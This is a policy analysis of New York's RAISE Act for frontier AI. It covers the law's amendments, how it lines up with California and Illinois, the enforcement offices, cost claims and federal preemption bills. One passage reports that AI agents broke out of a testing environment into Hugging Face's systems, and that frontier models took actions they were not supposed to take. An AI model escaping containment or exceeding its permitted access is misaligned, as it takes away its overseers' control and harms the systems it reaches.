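Large companies now have little to fear from the fines. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and far less for the biggest developers. Berman and Oberfield call the stakes "modest". The law now depends mainly on companies' concern for their reputations, a feature Omaar had approved of in SB 53.

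The American Innovators Network had said the bill would hurt startups. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the group thanked Hochul for recognising the needs of "Little Tech" but said that small developers still faced a growing patchwork of state rules. The law covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they are unlikely to be very small. Those below the revenue threshold have only light duties, though removing the cost test may bring more of them under the law as computing gets cheaper.

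The changes did not meet ITIF's objection to rules based on size rather than risk. The amended law has the same revenue test that Omaar criticised in California, and it no longer covers cheap models distilled from frontier ones. A small but dangerous model is therefore more likely to fall outside the law than it was under the June text.

The rewrite did much more to reduce the differences between states. Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final deal. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told The New York Times that a single federal standard would still be best, but that having similar laws in the two states was "a big step in the right direction". Lehane shares ITIF's preference for federal law, but his conclusion about New York was nearly the opposite of Omaar's. Anthropic is one of ITIF's donors, so ITIF's affiliate did not simply repeat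 a funder's position on this law.

Some duplication remains, partly because the negotiators added the ownership filing and the fees that Omaar criticised. The filing is lighter than her description suggests, because only privately or closely held companies must list owners of 5 percent or more, while publicly traded ones list only owners of at least 50 percent. The new office can accept reports made under equivalent federal rules in place of New York's own, but the law does not let it accept reports made to California in the same way. Extending that power to other states' rules would have answered much of Omaar's complaint about duplicate incident reports. The office can also add reporting duties, which could widen the gap between the two states' rules again.

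Many supporters of regulation thought Hochul had conceded too much. Field described the bill as "defanged", and Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that both states' laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the law as a new minimum standard for AI safety. The criticism of Hochul's concessions is strongest on incident reports and the release ban, where the state gave up chances to act before anyone was hurt. It is weaker on transparency, since the public will now see summaries of test results.

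The changes left the coalition's other objections mostly unaddressed. Nobody produced the comparison of costs and benefits that the coalition had requested in its letter. The amended law also exempts by name Empire AI, the research consortium whose special treatment the coalition had questioned. Only a veto would have met Castro's objection that no single state should set the rules for AI. Hochul took the opposite view when she announced the signing, writing on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

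## Has New York's law led to conflicting state rules?

So far, New York's law has led to some duplicated work but not to conflicting rules. By December 2026, three states had passed safety laws for frontier AI. The laws differ on deadlines, fees and audits, but analysts who compare them describe additional duties rather than contradictory ones. New York's duties begin on January 1, 2027, so no developer has a record of complying with them, and there is not yet evidence of what the laws cost.

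The coalition that wrote to New York's leaders in May 2025 to oppose the RAISE Act predicted that it would set a precedent that would chill innovation nationwide. Omaar, writing about California, predicted that other states would adopt the idea of a safety law but write different details. Her prediction is easier to check because Illinois has since passed its own law.

### Illinois copied the text and added audits

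Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially identical". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, also finds in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

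This is good evidence against Omaar's prediction, though it comes from only two states that followed California. New York's contribution is harder to judge. The shared wording came from California, and Illinois might have copied it whatever Hochul did. But if she had signed the June 2025 text unchanged, Illinois would have had two quite different models to choose from.

In February 2026, before Illinois acted, Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that developers were "not yet facing the substantial additional compliance burden" that supporters of preemption had anticipated. They noted that legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced bills overlapping with SB 53. Their conclusion is a reasonable forecast, but they based it on a comparison of the texts of two laws, one of which was not in force, rather than on measured compliance burdens.

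Illinois then required developers to hire outside auditors, which neither of the other states does. The auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bullock doubts that this will work well, because the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient, and the law gives Illinois no explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. He considers the law well drafted and blames the state's limited capacity.

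A large developer can still use one safety framework in all three states if it is detailed enough for New York. The developer must also register and pay fees in New York, report incidents separately to New York and California, and hire an auditor for Illinois once that requirement takes effect. Omaar complained about this layering, though the developer needs to do most of the writing and testing behind the framework only once.

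### What New York's office could change

One difference between New York's law and California's SB 53 reduces compliance work. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 lacks New York's explicit exemption for academic research. A university could therefore fall under California's law and not New York's, but this difference would not give it any extra work.

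The power to write new rules matters more, because new rules could make the two states' laws diverge again. That power belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rule-making and enforcement authority as broad. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says some of the law's provisions are still a "marked departure" from California's after the amendment.

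Bullock gives an example of what DIGIT might want to fix. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. New York could try by specifying what a framework must contain, and xAI would probably then publish the longer document everywhere. But Bullock warns that practical and constitutional limits may stop a New York financial regulator from supervising Californian software companies very closely.

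### RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that would move New York's rules much further from those of the other two states. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill, S10731, would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion over three years developing their models, including well-funded companies that have not yet released a product.

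These companies would have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, and whether they were using models to speed up the development of later ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. State-licensed independent examiners would check their safety practices and risk assessments.

DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

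Much of this would restore what the sponsors gave up in 2025. The first draft of the RAISE Act required independent audits, and the June text had a spending test and expressly allowed court orders. The limits on computing are new and are the part most likely to justify the coalition's fear of New York as a national regulator. Although a company can keep a model out of one state, it cannot use less computing to train that model for New York than for Texas. For the reasons Bullock gives, it is doubtful that New York could enforce such a limit against a developer based elsewhere. If it could, it would be deciding how fast that company could build models for everyone.

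The audit rules could also conflict. Illinois requires a competent auditor, while New York would require one with a New York licence. A developer might satisfy both by hiring a licensed auditor for a single audit, but only if each state accepted the form of the other's audit.

Supporters argue that recent events have made the first law outdated. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, told StateScoop that models at every major frontier company had taken actions they were not supposed to take. In July, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Snyder said the outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information. That is a fair argument for giving examiners a legal right to see records, but a weaker one for limits on computing, since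 a more secure test environment might have prevented the same incident.

The critics were right that more legislation would follow the first law. StateScoop reports that the law was designed as a first step, and Bullock writes that the three state laws were always meant as a foundation rather than a stable end point. But the bill is still a proposal. New York's two-year legislative term ends on December 31, so unless lawmakers pass the bill this month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

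California may move in the same direction. When Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time appointment in September, she said New York could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Spangler notes that Newsom had also recently proposed kill switches, two years after he vetoed SB 1047 and its shutdown requirement. If both states adopt the idea, their rules will become stricter but won't necessarily diverge.

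### Preparing for January 2027

DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who headed compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Gilman will oversee the introduction of the law. The office must also publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large frontier developers have until January 1 to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit a week after the portal opened. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help the office's other investigators,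 and develop policy proposals. It was still hiring in mid-November.

The two offices share enforcement. DIGIT receives registrations and incident reports and can itself fine companies for certain failures to disclose information or pay fees. James's unit can sue large developers over missing reports and false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance.

In September, James's office also publicised a portal through which technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the whistleblower rules that negotiators left out of the law, but it does not protect the people who use it. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that New York's existing whistleblower law may provide some protection.

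It is less clear what the state will do with the information. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither New York's law nor California's specifies how officials should analyse incident reports or companies' assessments of the models they use internally. A small office could easily end up storing these documents and seldom reading them. That would waste the companies' effort and weaken the case for New York's shorter deadline, which is useful only if someone can act on a report within days.

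### What is known about the cost

Nobody can yet measure how much New York's law adds to a developer's costs. The fees depend on the budget of an office that is still hiring, and the first incident reports are at least weeks away.

The largest figure in the debate comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. He estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is additional tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. So about 94 percent of the figure depends on a forecast of economic growth based on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure covers state AI laws of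 every kind and does not measure what companies spend on compliance.

CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These laws are a patchwork, but SB 53 was the only frontier safety law any state had enacted when CCIA published the count. The others deal with different uses of AI and would exist without the RAISE Act. In 2026, Connecticut added another broad AI law, SB 5. Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though CCIA had asked for a veto and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment".

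California's law has been in force since January 2026, so it offers some indirect evidence. The xAI framework suggests that a company can meet California's minimum requirement quite cheaply. Complying with New York's law will probably cost more, because it requires more detail and imposes fees.

Neither Spangler's September account of DIGIT nor EconoTimes' November account mentions a developer leaving New York or withholding a model from the state. This is weak evidence that no developer will, because companies have little reason to leave before the duties begin.

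### The executive order and its task force

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving federal broadband programme money left for purposes other than building networks. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override state rules.

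Phillips-Robins and Singer expected little of this to stop New York. The FCC has never regulated AI developers in this way, and they thought it probably lacks legal authority to override state AI laws. They also saw signs that frontier safety laws were no longer the main target. A leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version did not. CIO Dive reported that the published version instead named Colorado, for a law against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced that law with one that Bullock calls less onerous and friendlier to business.

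A lawsuit against the RAISE Act remains a threat, but neither Spangler's September report, which mentions the task force, nor Broadband Breakfast's November 29 survey of the preemption fight mentions a case. The White House has not softened its position on state laws in general. An official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

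The federal government could reduce the duplication without overriding state laws. New York's office can accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules, which may include guidance as well as laws, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A federal agency could publish a voluntary reporting standard, and New York could let companies follow it. The fees, registration and Illinois audits would remain.

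### Preemption bills in Congress

Phillips-Robins and Singer considered Congress the most likely source of preemption. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call covered the draft that day in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

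The draft would have created federal versions of the states' main requirements. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo regular independent audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that now has no regulatory powers, would receive $100 million a year and license the auditors. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, and notes that some of its transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53.

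In exchange, the draft would block for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before it deploys a model, including training, fine-tuning, testing and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. That definition would cover the New York, California and Illinois laws and RAISE Act 2.0's limits on computing.

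Bullock argues that the clause would reach much further. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. If courts read the AI clause the same way, they would judge a state law by what it does rather than by how legislators describe it. They might strike down a rule about how chatbots treat children if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock would accept replacing state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones, but he thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good, mainly because it would also block stronger state laws through 2029.

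OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange two days before the draft appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls the company's plan "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The plan treats the state laws as a template for the national standard, whereas Omaar expected them to be an obstacle.

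On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the earlier draft. Trahan was among the bill's five original cosponsors, and the duties it places on developers vary with their size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" left some doubt about whether this clause covered the existing RAISE Act, but it would clearly have blocked the audits in the RAISE Act's proposed successor.

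On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. On November 19, after elections that gave Democrats the next House majority, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision changes the preemption clause into a "floor", meaning that Congress would set minimum requirements and more protective state laws would survive.

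A federal floor would probably preserve New York's 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were longer. The ownership filing and the fees are less certain to survive, because it is hard to say that either protects the public more. Developers would still have to follow stricter state rules, so a floor would not give ITIF or CCIA the single rulebook they want. As of November 29, Trahan had not released the bill's full text. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, two days after New York's duties begin.
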